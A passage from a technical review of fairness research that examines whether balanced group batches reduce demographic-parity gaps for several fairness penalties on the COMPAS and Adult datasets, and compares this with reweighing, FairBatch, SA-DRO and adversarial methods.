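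Prejudice Remover had almost no effect on COMPAS with either kind of batch. Its gender gaps were 13.6 and 12.6 points, both very close to the benchmark's 13.4 for models with no penalty (standard deviation 2.5 across runs). Its race gaps were 15.1 and 14.2 points, both within one standard deviation of the benchmark's 16.8. A likely reason is that the penalty is small. Even at the benchmark's highest weight, it adds only about 0.001 to the loss when women's and men's mean scores differ by 0.06. On Adult, Prejudice Remover had the smallest gap, or tied for it, both before and after balancing.

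Balancing reversed the order of the methods only for race in Adult, where DiffDP had a slightly smaller gap than HSIC with ordinary batches but a much larger one with balanced batches. The order stayed the same in the other cases, apart from the tie for gender in Adult.

The choice of penalty and weight often mattered more than the choice of batch. On COMPAS, DiffDP with ordinary batches had a gap of 2.6 points for gender, about a fifth of the gap for Prejudice Remover with balanced batches. For race in Adult, Prejudice Remover with ordinary batches had half the gap of DiffDP with balanced batches. These differences do not show which penalty is best, because the methods may have been at very different points in the trade-off between gap and accuracy. Han, Chi and colleagues found that HSIC had the best overall trade-off across the benchmark's datasets, especially on tabular datasets such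 as COMPAS and Adult.

### Which gap the tables report

Laakom and colleagues define the demographic-parity gap as a difference in mean scores, but their tables label the figures only "DP", and the larger COMPAS figures look more like gaps in yes/no predictions. In the benchmark, models without a penalty have mean-score gaps of at most about 6 points for gender and 8 for race. Prejudice Remover's gaps are about twice as large, at 13 to 15 points, but its penalty on dependence between score and group should not double the mean-score gap. The benchmark's gaps in yes/no predictions, 13.4 and 16.8 points, are much closer to those figures.

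Another possible explanation is that the models in the 2025 experiment gave scores closer to 0 or 1 than the benchmark's models did. They trained on at most 2,500 COMPAS records and may have memorized them, and networks that memorize their training data tend to give scores close to 0 or 1. As scores move toward 0 and 1, the mean-score gap approaches the gap in yes/no predictions.

The smallest COMPAS figures also seem too small to come from yes/no predictions, because chance alone would usually produce a difference of more than 0.3 points between 476 women and 2,024 men. The choice of measure matters less on Adult.

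Prejudice Remover fails on COMPAS whichever kind of gap the tables contain. If they contain yes/no gaps, its results are about the same as with no penalty. If they contain mean-score gaps, its results are worse than those of the benchmark's unpenalized models.

### Accuracy

A classifier that answers "no" for everyone has a demographic-parity gap of zero, but it would be right 54 percent of the time on COMPAS and 75 percent on Adult, compared with about 67 and 85 percent for the benchmark's unpenalized models. A fairness method is useful only if it reduces the gap without losing most of that extra accuracy.

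Laakom and colleagues plot average test accuracy against training size for the three penalties, but only for gender in COMPAS. They report no accuracy results for balanced batches with race in COMPAS or with either attribute in Adult. They also give no accuracy numbers in the text or tables and do not discuss whether balancing changed accuracy, so the paper provides no numerical estimate of any accuracy lost in reducing the gaps.

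The loss of accuracy matters because discarding most of a classifier's predictions can also shrink the gap. Suppose a COMPAS classifier is 67 percent accurate and has a gender gap of 9.8 points, the same gap as HSIC with ordinary batches. Predicting "no" for a random 92 percent of defendants, regardless of the classifier's output, would reduce the gap to 0.8 points, the same as HSIC with balanced batches. But accuracy would fall to about 55 percent, barely better than predicting "no" for everyone.

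On Adult, the same trick looks less damaging to accuracy. Suppose a classifier is right 85 percent of the time and has HSIC's ordinary-batch gap of 8.6 points for race. Changing 79 percent of its predictions to "no", whatever they were before, would reduce the gap to 1.8 points and leave accuracy at about 77 percent. Answering "no" for everyone would be only two points less accurate, so accuracy figures for Adult need this baseline beside them.

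There is no evidence that balanced batches worked this way. But test gaps alone are not enough to rule it out, and accuracy matters most for the largest reductions.

Overall accuracy can also stay nearly the same while accuracy within groups changes. COMPAS has about four times as many men as women, so if accuracy rose by four points for women and fell by one point for men, overall accuracy would hardly change. Separate figures for women and men would show whether balancing had shifted errors from one group to the other.

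### Missing comparisons

The experiment did not include ERM models trained on balanced batches, so it cannot separate the effect of balancing on the penalty from its effect on the prediction task. Even the direction of the second effect is uncertain. About 35 percent of the women in COMPAS were recidivists, compared with 46 percent of people overall. A model that gave women more weight might learn to predict fewer arrests for them, which would widen the gap.

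Prejudice Remover on COMPAS is the closest match to this missing control because the penalty had so little effect there. If those models behave like ERM models, balancing without an effective penalty reduces the gap by about one point. Balancing reduced the HSIC gap for gender by 9.0 points, so most of that improvement would come from a change in how the penalty works. This evidence is indirect and comes from one dataset. Adult has no equivalent because all three penalties reduced the gap there.

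A comparison between balanced batches and a larger penalty weight is also missing. Suppose that ordinary batches with a weight of 1 give a 3-point gap and 66 percent accuracy, while balanced batches with the same weight give a 1-point gap and 64 percent accuracy. If ordinary batches with a weight of 2 match the balanced result, balancing has no advantage over a larger weight. Using the same weight for both kinds of batch does not rule this out, because balancing can change the size of the penalty even when the groups' mean scores stay the same.

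A better test would train models at many weights with each kind of batch, then compare the gaps of equally accurate models. This would be feasible, since Han, Chi and colleagues used 27,568 runs to produce their trade-off plots for several datasets and five methods, less than a quarter of the number behind the balanced-batch tables.

The tables also leave out the training gap, which would show whether fairness generalized better or the penalty worked better on the training data. For gender in COMPAS, Laakom and colleagues plot the average test gap and the average fairness generalization error, whose difference is the training gap. They do not give the numbers or use them to explain the improvement, and they have no such plots for balanced batches with race in COMPAS or with Adult.

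Test gaps alone put only a loose limit on the generalization error. A training gap cannot be negative, so the average generalization error cannot exceed the average test gap. For DiffDP and gender in COMPAS, that limit was 2.6 points with ordinary batches and 0.3 with balanced ones, so better generalization could explain anywhere from none to nearly all of the improvement.

The tables give averages without standard deviations. This matters most for Prejudice Remover on COMPAS, where balancing changed the gap by only about one point. An average over 1,050 runs is much more precise than a single run, but how precise is hard to calculate because the runs share so many records. The consistent direction of the results is stronger evidence than any single small difference. If balancing had no effect and the twelve comparisons were independent, the probability that all of them would favor balanced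 batches would be 1 in 4,096. They are not independent, so the true probability is higher, but a chance result would still have to recur across two datasets and three penalties.

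## How the effect changes with dataset size

The theory behind balanced batches suggests that they work by improving generalization. If so, they should help most with small training sets, where models generalize worst. On COMPAS, that was true only for Prejudice Remover. For DiffDP and HSIC, balancing reduced the test gap more with 2,500 training records than with 250. On Adult, training set size made little difference.

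### COMPAS, from 250 to 2,500 records

Laakom and colleagues repeated the comparison at six training sizes. Each cell below gives the average test gap in percentage points, first with ordinary batches and then with balanced ones.

| Attribute and penalty | 250 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, DiffDP | 5.6 → 4.2 | 4.4 → 2.5 | 3.5 → 0.9 | 2.8 → 0.5 | 2.5 → 0.3 | 2.6 → 0.3 |
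| Gender, HSIC | 10.1 → 5.9 | 9.8 → 4.4 | 10.1 → 2.2 | 9.9 → 1.6 | 9.7 → 1.0 | 9.8 → 0.8 |
| Gender, Prejudice Remover | 12.8 → 10.6 | 13.4 → 11.9 | 13.8 → 12.5 | 13.7 → 12.6 | 13.7 → 12.6 | 13.6 → 12.6 |
| Race, DiffDP | 5.3 → 4.5 | 3.7 → 2.4 | 2.6 → 1.1 | 2.0 → 0.7 | 1.7 → 0.6 | 1.7 → 0.5 |
| Race, HSIC | 8.8 → 6.9 | 7.2 → 4.8 | 6.2 → 2.7 | 5.6 → 2.2 | 5.5 → 1.8 | 5.5 → 1.6 |
| Race, Prejudice Remover | 15.9 → 14.4 | 16.2 → 14.9 | 15.4 → 14.7 | 14.9 → 14.2 | 15.0 → 14.3 | 15.1 → 14.2 |

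For gender, the factor by which balancing reduced the gap rose from 1.3 to 8.7 for DiffDP and from 1.7 to 12.3 for HSIC. For race, it rose from 1.2 to 3.4 for DiffDP and from 1.3 to 3.4 for HSIC. Prejudice Remover's factor fell slightly, from 1.2 to 1.1 for gender and from 1.10 to 1.06 for race.

Since ratios are unreliable when the balanced gap is very small, the next table gives the reductions in percentage points.

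| Attribute and penalty | 250 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, DiffDP | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Gender, HSIC | 4.2 | 5.4 | 7.9 | 8.3 | 8.7 | 9.0 |
| Gender, Prejudice Remover | 2.2 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Race, DiffDP | 0.8 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Race, HSIC | 1.9 | 2.4 | 3.5 | 3.4 | 3.7 | 3.9 |
| Race, Prejudice Remover | 1.5 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

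HSIC's reduction roughly doubled for both attributes. DiffDP's reduction grew up to 1,000 records and then fell slightly. Its ratio kept rising because the balanced gap was already so small that a few tenths of a point changed the ratio substantially.

With DiffDP, more data and balanced batches partly substitute for each other. The gender gap was 2.5 points with 500 records and balanced batches, the same as with 2,000 records and ordinary batches. With HSIC and ordinary batches, extra data barely changed the gender gap, which stayed between 9.7 and 10.1 points. Balancing batches at the smallest size, 250 records, gave a smaller gap than increasing the data tenfold without balancing.

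Balancing reduced the gaps for DiffDP and HSIC by the smallest percentage when the dataset was smallest. At 250 records, it removed 25 percent of DiffDP's gender gap and 15 percent of its race gap. This may be partly because a test set with only about 48 women produces sizable gaps by chance, however the model was trained.

Prejudice Remover's gender gap grew slightly with more data under both kinds of batch. The penalty had little effect on COMPAS, so these models probably behaved much like unpenalized ones. With more records, such a model can more accurately learn the real difference in recidivism between men and women, which its predictions will then reflect.

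### Fairness overfitting

Laakom and colleagues ran the experiment because of a pattern they call fairness overfitting. They trained ERM and the three penalties on COMPAS, with gender as the sensitive attribute and ordinary batches. At each dataset size, they plotted the training gap, the test gap and the difference between them, which is the fairness generalization error. All four methods had a noticeable error, and it was largest with little data. Compared with ERM, some penalties reduced the error slightly and others increased it, in some cases to about twice the size.

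A penalty can double the generalization error and still make a model much fairer. Suppose ERM has a training gap of 12 points and a test gap of 13, while a penalized model has a training gap of 1 point and a test gap of 3. The generalization error rises from 1 point to 2, but the test gap falls by 10 points. The penalty acts on the training data, so it naturally reduces the gap more there than on test data.

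*Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks* (2021) had already reported that neural networks with enough parameters to overfit their training data can similarly appear fair during training but be unfair on test data. Fairness constraints sometimes made the test results worse. Optimizing fairness on a separate holdout set did not solve the problem.

One explanation for such failures does not apply to demographic parity. *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime* (2022) studied MinDiff, a penalty on differences between the groups' errors. A network that fits every training label perfectly makes no errors in either group, so the penalty has nothing to correct. Demographic parity compares predictions instead of errors, so a penalty on it would still have a gap to reduce even if the network had memorized every COMPAS label.

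Theory also suggests that the generalization error should shrink as data accumulate, provided that the information the model retains about its training data grows more slowly than the number of records. If that information stays constant, the limit that Zamani and colleagues prove for the error falls by a factor of 3.2 between 250 and 2,500 records. If the information grows with the logarithm of the number of records, the limit falls by a factor of 2.7.

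The training schedule probably helps meet this condition. Training always lasts 150 steps, so a run with batches of 32 would use each record about 19 times in a set of 250 but only about twice in a set of 2,500. A larger training set therefore gives the model more people to learn from and fewer chances to memorize each one. The experiment does not separate these two effects.

### How much of the gain could come from better generalization?

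The test gap is the sum of the training gap and the generalization error, so balancing can reduce it by reducing either one. If balancing cut the generalization error by the same proportion at every dataset size, its benefit would shrink along with that error. Assuming the error falls by a factor of 3.2 between 250 and 2,500 records, HSIC's 4.2-point reduction for gender at 250 would fall to about 1.3 points at 2,500, but the actual reduction at 2,500 was 9.0 points.

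Balancing might still become better at reducing the generalization error as the dataset grows. For example, if the error fell from 5 points to 3 with ordinary batches and from 4 points to 0.5 with balanced ones, the benefit of balancing would grow from 1 point to 2.5, even with no change in the training gap.

For HSIC and gender, lower generalization error is unlikely to explain the full reduction at 2,500 records. To do so, the generalization error with ordinary batches would have to be at least 9.0 points. At 250 records it could have been at most 10.1 points, the entire test gap. It would then have fallen by at most 11 percent while the dataset grew tenfold, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that fairness overfitting is mainly a problem of small datasets.

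Assuming a rate of decline in generalization error gives a rough upper limit on how much generalization can explain. The table shows the most favorable case for generalization, in which the training gap at 250 records was zero and the whole test gap was generalization error. The figures, in percentage points, are calculated by assuming that this error fell by a factor of 3.2 by 2,500 records and that balancing eliminated whatever was left.

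| COMPAS, 2,500 records | Reduction in test gap | Most that generalization could explain | Least that must come from the training gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, HSIC | 9.0 | 3.2 | 5.8 |
| Gender, DiffDP | 2.3 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Race, HSIC | 3.9 | 2.8 | 1.1 |
| Race, DiffDP | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 |

For HSIC and gender, at least 64 percent of the benefit would come from a smaller training gap, which means balancing mainly helped by making the penalty work better on the training data. Using the slower rate of decline, a factor of 2.7, lowers the minimum only from 5.8 points to 5.2.

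The case is weaker for DiffDP, because better generalization could explain most of its benefit for gender and all of it for race. But this requires the extreme assumption that a model trained on 250 records has no training gap. If half of the test gap at that size was generalization error, a smaller training gap would account for at least 1.4 points of the 2.3-point benefit for DiffDP and gender, and at least 7.4 of the 9.0 points for HSIC.

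This is all inferred from test gaps, and it depends on how quickly the generalization error falls. Laakom and colleagues plot generalization curves for gender in COMPAS, which allow a direct check. If the inference is right, HSIC's generalization error with ordinary batches should be no more than about 3 points at 2,500 records, which would leave a training gap of nearly 7 points. The estimate remains unconfirmed because the numbers for the curves are unpublished.

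With Prejudice Remover, by contrast, the benefit of balancing shrank as the dataset grew, from 2.2 points to 1.0 for gender and from 1.5 to 0.9 for race. This would be expected if balancing mostly improved generalization, but there could be other causes. At 250 records, balanced batches would use each woman's record about 50 times. A model trained that way may make noisier predictions for women, which could narrow the gap but reduce accuracy.

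A smaller training gap at large sizes is plausible because the batches do not grow with the dataset. If the batch size was 32 throughout, an ordinary batch contained about six women whether the training set had 250 records or 2,500, so any problem with calculating a penalty from six women would persist. *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* (2025) describes a benefit of balancing that also does not depend on dataset size. If every batch has the same number of people from each group, each batch gives an unbiased estimate of how changing the model's parameters would change its measure of demographic parity.

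### Adult, from 7,500 to 20,000 records

On Adult, the gaps barely changed with training size. The table again shows ordinary batches first and balanced batches second, in percentage points.

| Attribute and penalty | 7,500 | 10,000 | 15,000 | 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, DiffDP | 3.8 → 2.0 | 3.7 → 2.0 | 3.9 → 2.1 | 3.8 → 2.0 |
| Gender, HSIC | 2.6 → 0.9 | 2.5 → 0.5 | 2.5 → 0.7 | 2.6 → 0.7 |
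| Gender, Prejudice Remover | 2.7 → 0.8 | 2.6 → 0.7 | 2.6 → 0.7 | 2.6 → 0.7 |
| Race, DiffDP | 8.3 → 6.3 | 8.3 → 6.3 | 8.4 → 6.4 | 8.4 → 6.3 |
| Race, HSIC | 8.7 → 2.6 | 8.6 → 2.3 | 8.6 → 1.9 | 8.6 → 1.8 |
| Race, Prejudice Remover | 3.5 → 1.1 | 3.3 → 0.9 | 3.2 → 0.7 | 3.1 → 0.6 |

Eight of the twelve series ended within 0.1 points of where they started. The clearest declines were for race, where HSIC's gap with balanced batches fell by 0.8 points and Prejudice Remover's gap fell by about half a point with either kind of batch. These small declines raised the ratio of the gap with ordinary batches to the gap with balanced batches from 3.3 to 4.8 for HSIC and from 3.2 to 5.2 for Prejudice Remover. In percentage points, the benefit of balancing grew by 0.7 for HSIC and hardly at all for Prejudice Remover.

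Flat test gaps suggest that there was little fairness overfitting left to correct. If generalization error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of records, it should be 39 percent smaller at 20,000 records than at 7,500, yet DiffDP's race gap with balanced batches stayed at about 6.3 points. Either generalization error was a small part of that gap, or the training gap rose by just enough to cancel the improvement. The first explanation is simpler. If it is right, more data of the same kind would not reduce the gap much further, but a larger penalty weight might.

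### Dataset size or dataset?

The largest COMPAS training set has 2,500 records and the smallest Adult one has 7,500, so every comparison between sizes on either side of that gap also compares COMPAS with Adult. The results therefore do not support joining the two datasets into one curve in which the benefit of balancing grows up to a few thousand records and then levels off.

The datasets differ in group shares, base rates and number of features, and possibly in the penalty weights used. Han and colleagues also chose the benchmark's batch sizes according to the size of the full dataset, using 32 for COMPAS and 1,024 for Adult. An ordinary Adult batch therefore contains far more people from the smaller group than a balanced COMPAS batch does.

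There is no simple way to correct for batch size. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) tested batches of 32 to 1,024 on seven datasets. The demographic-parity gap increased with batch size on two collections of skin images, but the pattern was not consistent across the datasets, and the effects were fairly small. The benchmark varied only batch size, so it does not show how batch size interacts with balancing.

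The number of times each record is used seems less likely to explain the difference. At the benchmark's settings, a run on 7,500 Adult records uses each one about 20 times on average, almost the same as a run on 250 COMPAS records. A run on 20,000 Adult records uses each one about eight times. The average falls by a similar amount on COMPAS between 250 and 500 records, and there DiffDP's gender gap with balanced batches fell from 4.2 points to 2.5, while on Adult the gap did not change.

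Training on small samples of Adult would be the easiest way to separate the effect of dataset size from other differences between Adult and COMPAS. The COMPAS training sets can't be made much larger, because each run needs a test set of the same size, which limits training to 3,086 records. Training on 250 to 2,500 Adult records, once with batches of 32 and once with batches of 1,024 drawn with replacement, would show whether the benefit of balancing also grows with the amount of data on Adult.

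## Experiments that vary sampling and the fairness penalty separately

Laakom and colleagues' balanced batches changed the prediction loss and the fairness penalty together. Other, mostly older experiments changed one at a time. In these, equalizing group sizes alone barely improved demographic parity. Balancing the data used to compute the fairness penalty had a strong effect, while giving the smaller group more weight in the prediction loss mainly changed which group's predictions moved.

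### Equal group sizes without a penalty

Suppose that 30 percent of a larger group and 10 percent of a smaller one have a positive label. A model is calibrated within a group if each score equals the fraction of members with that score who have a positive label. For example, 40 percent of the members with a score of 0.4 have a positive label. The group's mean score then equals its base rate, so a model that is calibrated in both groups has mean scores of 0.30 and 0.10, a gap of 0.20.

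Sampling the groups in a different ratio does not change that gap. Raising the smaller group's share of each batch from a tenth to a half lowers the batch's overall base rate from 0.28 to 0.20, but the labels within each group stay the same. A calibrated model's predictions must therefore still average 0.30 for the larger group and 0.10 for the smaller one. Even a perfect predictor would have this gap, and *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) gives this as one of its objections to demographic parity.

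The argument is weaker for models that can't tell which group a person belongs to, because they may not be calibrated within each group. Take a model whose only input is a yes/no feature that 60 percent of group 0 and 40 percent of group 1 have. In group 0, 40 percent of people with the feature and 15 percent of those without it have a positive label. In group 1, the figure is 10 percent either way. The base rates are again 0.30 and 0.10, but the model must give the same score to everyone with the same feature value. The effect of balancing then depends on which group is smaller. If group 1 makes up a tenth of the data, balancing lowers the gap in mean scores from 4.7 percentage points to 3.2. If group 0 does, balancing raises the gap from 0.8 points to 3.2.

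### FairBatch and its baselines

The clearest measurements come from *FairBatch* (Roh, Lee and colleagues, 2021), which compared several ways of changing the training data or the training method. The experiments used logistic regression, a simple model with one weight per input, and took gender as the sensitive attribute. The figures below are averages over ten random seeds. Accuracy is in percent, and disparity is in percentage points with its standard deviation.

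| Method | COMPAS accuracy | COMPAS disparity | Adult accuracy | Adult disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 68.1 | 19.2 ± 0.6 | 84.5 | 12.5 ± 0.1 |
| Equal group sizes, by discarding data | 67.7 | 20.5 ± 2.5 | 84.6 | 12.3 ± 0.2 |
| Reweighing by group and label | 68.5 | 10.3 ± 0.0 | 83.5 | 5.2 ± 0.3 |
| Fairness penalty | 68.4 | 8.3 ± 1.5 | 81.2 | 2.5 ± 0.6 |
| Adversary | 68.3 | 5.4 ± 1.9 | 81.5 | 1.8 ± 0.4 |
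| FairBatch | 68.1 | 3.6 ± 2.3 | 82.3 | 1.0 ± 0.5 |

Equalizing the group sizes raised the disparity slightly on COMPAS, lowered it slightly on Adult, and hardly changed accuracy. Roh and colleagues also tried enlarging the smaller group to match the larger one, which is closer to what balanced batches do, but omitted these results because they were similar.

*Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* (2026) compares balanced and uniform sampling on six measures of unfairness, including demographic parity. Balanced sampling did not necessarily improve fairness there either.

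The disparities in the table are not directly comparable with the gaps in other experiments. Roh and colleagues compare each group's rate of positive predictions with the overall rate and report the larger difference. With two groups, this equals the gap between the groups' rates multiplied by the larger group's share of the test data. If men make up 81 percent of the COMPAS test data, as in the full dataset, a disparity of 19.2 points corresponds to a gap of about 24 points. On Adult, a disparity of 12.5 points corresponds to a gap of about 18.5 points.

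A measure based on the largest difference from the overall rate can also change when the model does not. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) gives an example in which a model makes positive predictions for 80 percent of one group and 40 percent of the other. If the second group's share of the population rises from 10 to 50 percent, the overall rate falls from 76 to 60 percent. The largest difference from the overall rate falls from 36 points to 20, although the gap between the groups is still 40 points. Within one dataset, however, the factor for converting between this measure and the gap is the same for every method, so the percentage reductions in the table are comparable. Reweighing cut the disparity by 46 percent on COMPAS and 58 percent on Adult, while FairBatch cut it by 81 percent on COMPAS and 92 percent on Adult.

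The table has results for equal group sizes alone and for a penalty alone, but not for the two together, so it can't show whether they reinforce each other. The results do make it unlikely that balanced batches achieved their largest reductions only through the prediction loss, at least for gender.

### Changing the labels within each group

Reweighing and FairBatch both do something that group balancing does not: they change the mix of labels within each group. Reweighing gives every person with group $s$ and label $y$ the weight

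$$w=\frac{P(s)\,P(y)}{P(s,y)}$$

which is the share of the data that this combination would have if group and label were unrelated, divided by its actual share. The table applies this to the earlier base rates, with the smaller group making up a fifth of the data.

| Group and label | Share of data | Weight | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group, positive | 24% | 0.87 | 20.8% |
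| Larger group, negative | 56% | 1.06 | 59.2% |
| Smaller group, positive | 2% | 2.60 | 5.2% |
| Smaller group, negative | 18% | 0.82 | 14.8% |

Reweighing gives both groups a base rate of 26 percent, but they still make up 80 and 20 percent of the data. Balanced batches equalize the group sizes and leave each group's base rate unchanged.

After each pass through the training data, FairBatch measures the model's errors for each combination of group and label and slightly changes how often it samples from each combination. In the main version for demographic parity, each group keeps its natural share of the batch, and only the balance between positive and negative examples within the group changes. FairBatch's success is therefore not evidence for giving the two groups equal shares.

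Reweighing leaves about half of the disparity because the test data is unweighted. For example, a model trained on the reweighed data might give an average score of 0.60 to people with a positive label and 0.14 to people with a negative one, in both groups. With the weights, each group's mean score is 0.26. Without them, the larger group's mean is 0.28 and the smaller group's is 0.19, because a larger share of the larger group has a positive label. The remaining gap is the difference in base rates between the groups multiplied by the difference in scores between the labels, 0.20 × 0.46, or about 9 points. A model that separates the two labels better would leave more of the gap.

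Narrowing the gap this way can also harm one of the groups. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) tested reweighing on 3,000 simulated datasets of 10,000 people. In one condition, 13.5 percent of a group that made up a fifth of the data had a positive label, compared with 10 percent of everyone else. Reweighing brought the groups' rates of positive predictions closer together, but the smaller group's false negative rate (the share of positive cases that the model misses) rose by 6 percentage points, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members of the group. Overall accuracy was essentially unchanged, and the pattern was the same for six kinds of classifier.

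Group size matters because reweighing moves both groups to the overall base rate, which is closer to the larger group's. In this simulation the overall rate is 10.7 percent, so the smaller group's rate in the training data falls by 2.8 points and the larger group's rises by 0.7. With groups of equal size, each would move by 1.75 points. Consistent with this, Ionescu and colleagues found that the harm was greatest when the smaller group had the higher base rate.

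### Combining balanced data with a penalty

Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, used causal graphs to work out when balancing removes the dependence between predictions and group. A causal graph is a diagram of what influences what in the process that produced the data. They mostly analyze joint balancing, which makes group and label statistically independent, as reweighing does.

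Joint balancing gives demographic parity without a penalty if the features the model uses are related to group only through the label. Suppose the label is whether someone has a disease, and the features are symptoms that the disease causes in the same way in both groups. Once balancing makes the disease equally common in both groups, the symptoms are equally common too, and the model's scores have the same distribution in each group.

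The condition fails when group affects the features directly. In one of their examples, the groups are the same size and half of each has a positive label, so the data are already jointly balanced. The model's only feature is 1 if a person has a positive label, belongs to group 1, or both. The most accurate score is 2/3 when the feature is 1 and 0 otherwise. Everyone in group 1 has the feature, but only half of group 0 does, so the mean scores are 2/3 and 1/3, a gap of 33 points.

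Adding a penalty can close such a gap. Schrouff and colleagues prove that joint balancing gives demographic parity if the penalty makes predictions independent of group, either overall or among people with the same label. The first case is true by definition. But in both cases the proof is about the balanced data. In the reweighing example above, the two groups' mean scores were equal in the reweighed data but 9 points apart in the original data. A penalty on the difference in mean scores, calculated from jointly balanced batches, would have had no difference to correct.

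Batches that balance only the groups do not have this problem, because the people drawn from each group are still a random sample of it. A model with equal mean scores across groups in an unlimited supply of such batches would also have equal mean scores across groups in the original training data. This is a reason to balance only the groups when the aim is demographic parity on people in their natural proportions.

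Joint balancing can also make a penalty more damaging. Suppose skill and group both affect who gets hired, and skill is equally distributed in the two groups. If group 1 faces a higher bar, its hires are more skilled on average than group 0's hires. Joint balancing gives these people extra weight, which makes group 1 look more skilled than group 0. A penalty that removes all dependence on group then has to discard real information about skill. Schrouff and colleagues confirmed in a small simulation that joint balancing can create this dependence where none existed.

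They also tested the combination on Amazon reviews, where models predicted whether readers had found a review helpful. They added an artificial group marker to the text and penalized dependence between prediction and group during training. At similar penalty weights, models trained on jointly balanced data performed worse than models trained on the original data. Their warning that balancing can hinder a penalty does not apply directly to group-balanced batches, because these leave the distribution of skill within each group unchanged.

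### Which group moves

A penalty brings the two groups' rates together, but the rates can meet anywhere. Lei, Gohari and Farnia (2024), in *On the Inductive Biases of Demographic Parity-based Fair Learning Algorithms*, prove that under certain conditions they meet near the larger group's base rate. The reason is easiest to see for a model that could otherwise predict every label correctly. If both groups must have the same rate of positive predictions, $r$, then with base rates of 0.30 and 0.10 the share of wrong predictions is at least

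$$p_0\,|r-0.30|+p_1\,|r-0.10|$$

where $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the groups' shares of the data.

| Common rate of positive predictions | Minimum error, 80/20 split | Minimum error, equal groups |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4% | 10% |
| 20% | 10% | 10% |
| 10% | 16% | 10% |

The demographic-parity gap is zero in every row. With an 80/20 split, the solution that changes the fewest predictions leaves the larger group's predictions alone and raises the smaller group's rate to 30 percent. When the groups are equal in size, every common rate between 10 and 30 percent requires the same number of changes, so the group that was larger no longer determines the result.

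Balancing can therefore reduce accuracy on a population that is not balanced. If training on balanced batches led to a common rate of 20 percent, the minimum error in a population with an 80/20 split would be 10 percent instead of 4 percent. Balancing also does not remove the basic loss of accuracy that parity requires. Zhao and Gordon (2019) prove in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* that the groups' joint error has a lower limit when base rates differ. In the example, the two groups' error rates add up to at least 20 percent at any sampling ratio.

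Lei and colleagues' theorem covers models that do not meet the standard exactly. If the larger group's share is $1/2+\delta$ and the permitted violation of demographic parity is $\varepsilon$, every group's rate of positive predictions is within

$$\left(\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{4\delta}\right)\varepsilon$$

of the larger group's base rate. The factor in front of $\varepsilon$ is 1.3 for an 80/20 split and 25.5 for a 51/49 split, so the guarantee becomes useless as the groups approach equal size. The theorem assumes an unrestricted model and labels that depend only on features and group, but the same tendency appeared in experiments.

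For these experiments, Lei and colleagues selected data so that one group made up 80 percent of both the training and test sets. On COMPAS they compared non-white with white defendants, using 2,500 training and 750 test records. On Adult they compared men with women, using 15,000 training and 5,000 test records. They kept the group shares fixed and varied the penalty weight. They then added SA-DRO, which changes the group weights during training to protect against the least favorable mix of groups. The table gives the results for a neural network with a penalty on the estimated difference in positive rates.

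| Dataset and method | Positive rate, larger group | Positive rate, smaller group | Gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, no penalty | 54.0% | 25.3% | 28.7 | 68.0% |
| COMPAS, penalty | 53.7% | 51.0% | 2.7 | 66.8% |
| COMPAS, penalty and SA-DRO | 38.4% | 37.5% | 0.9 | 66.0% |
| Adult, no penalty | 26.0% | 7.7% | 18.3 | 85.1% |
| Adult, penalty | 25.0% | 22.7% | 2.3 | 83.2% |
| Adult, penalty and SA-DRO | 16.6% | 15.4% | 1.2 | 82.5% |

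On both datasets, the penalty left the larger group's rate almost unchanged and moved the smaller group's rate to match it. On COMPAS, this doubled the share of white defendants who were predicted to reoffend. With SA-DRO, the two rates met roughly halfway between their original values, and accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

SA-DRO's effect on the gap was inconsistent. With a second penalty, based on the strongest correlation between any function of the prediction and any function of the group, the gap fell from 2.1 to 1.7 points on COMPAS and rose from 1.9 to 2.1 on Adult. These changes are too small to mean much, especially on COMPAS, where the test set had only 150 white defendants.

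In another experiment, four organizations trained a shared model on separate parts of Adult without pooling their data. In one organization's data, 80 percent of the people were women, compared with 20 percent at the other three. With the first penalty, the shared model was 74.8 percent accurate at the mostly female organization, while a fair model that this organization trained on its own data was 79.0 percent accurate. SA-DRO raised the shared model's accuracy there to 79.3 percent, but the gap grew from 2.2 to 4.1 points. The gap also grew at the other three organizations, from 2.9 to 4.2 points. SA-DRO increased the gaps with another penalty too.

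SA-DRO differs from drawing half of each batch from each group because it neither fixes the group weights at equality nor gives the penalty more people from the smaller group. As a test of reweighting the prediction loss, it still suggests that giving the smaller group more weight changes which group's predictions get worse when parity is enforced more reliably than it narrows the gap.

### Balancing only the data for the fairness term

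In *Data Decisions and Theoretical Implications when Adversarially Learning Fair Representations*, Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2017) made the opposite change, balancing the data for the fairness term and leaving the data for the prediction task unchanged. Their fairness term was an adversary, a second classifier trained to predict a person's gender from the main network's internal representation. The main network was trained to predict income and to make gender harder for the adversary to predict.

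Beutel and colleagues trained an income predictor and an adversary on separate batches of 32 from the Adult dataset. The predictor always used the full training data. The adversary used a smaller set, usually of 2,000 people, with either the natural gender ratio or equal numbers of men and women. The researchers trained for 100,000 steps, repeated each experiment ten times and tested the models on 8,140 people.

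Without an adversary, the model had an accuracy of 82.3 percent and a demographic-parity gap of 19.1 points. With an adversary, balanced data improved fairness much more than unbalanced data did on every fairness measure in the study. It also made results more consistent between runs, but reduced accuracy more. The study shows the size of these effects only in graphs, so they can't be compared exactly with the reductions that Laakom and colleagues report.

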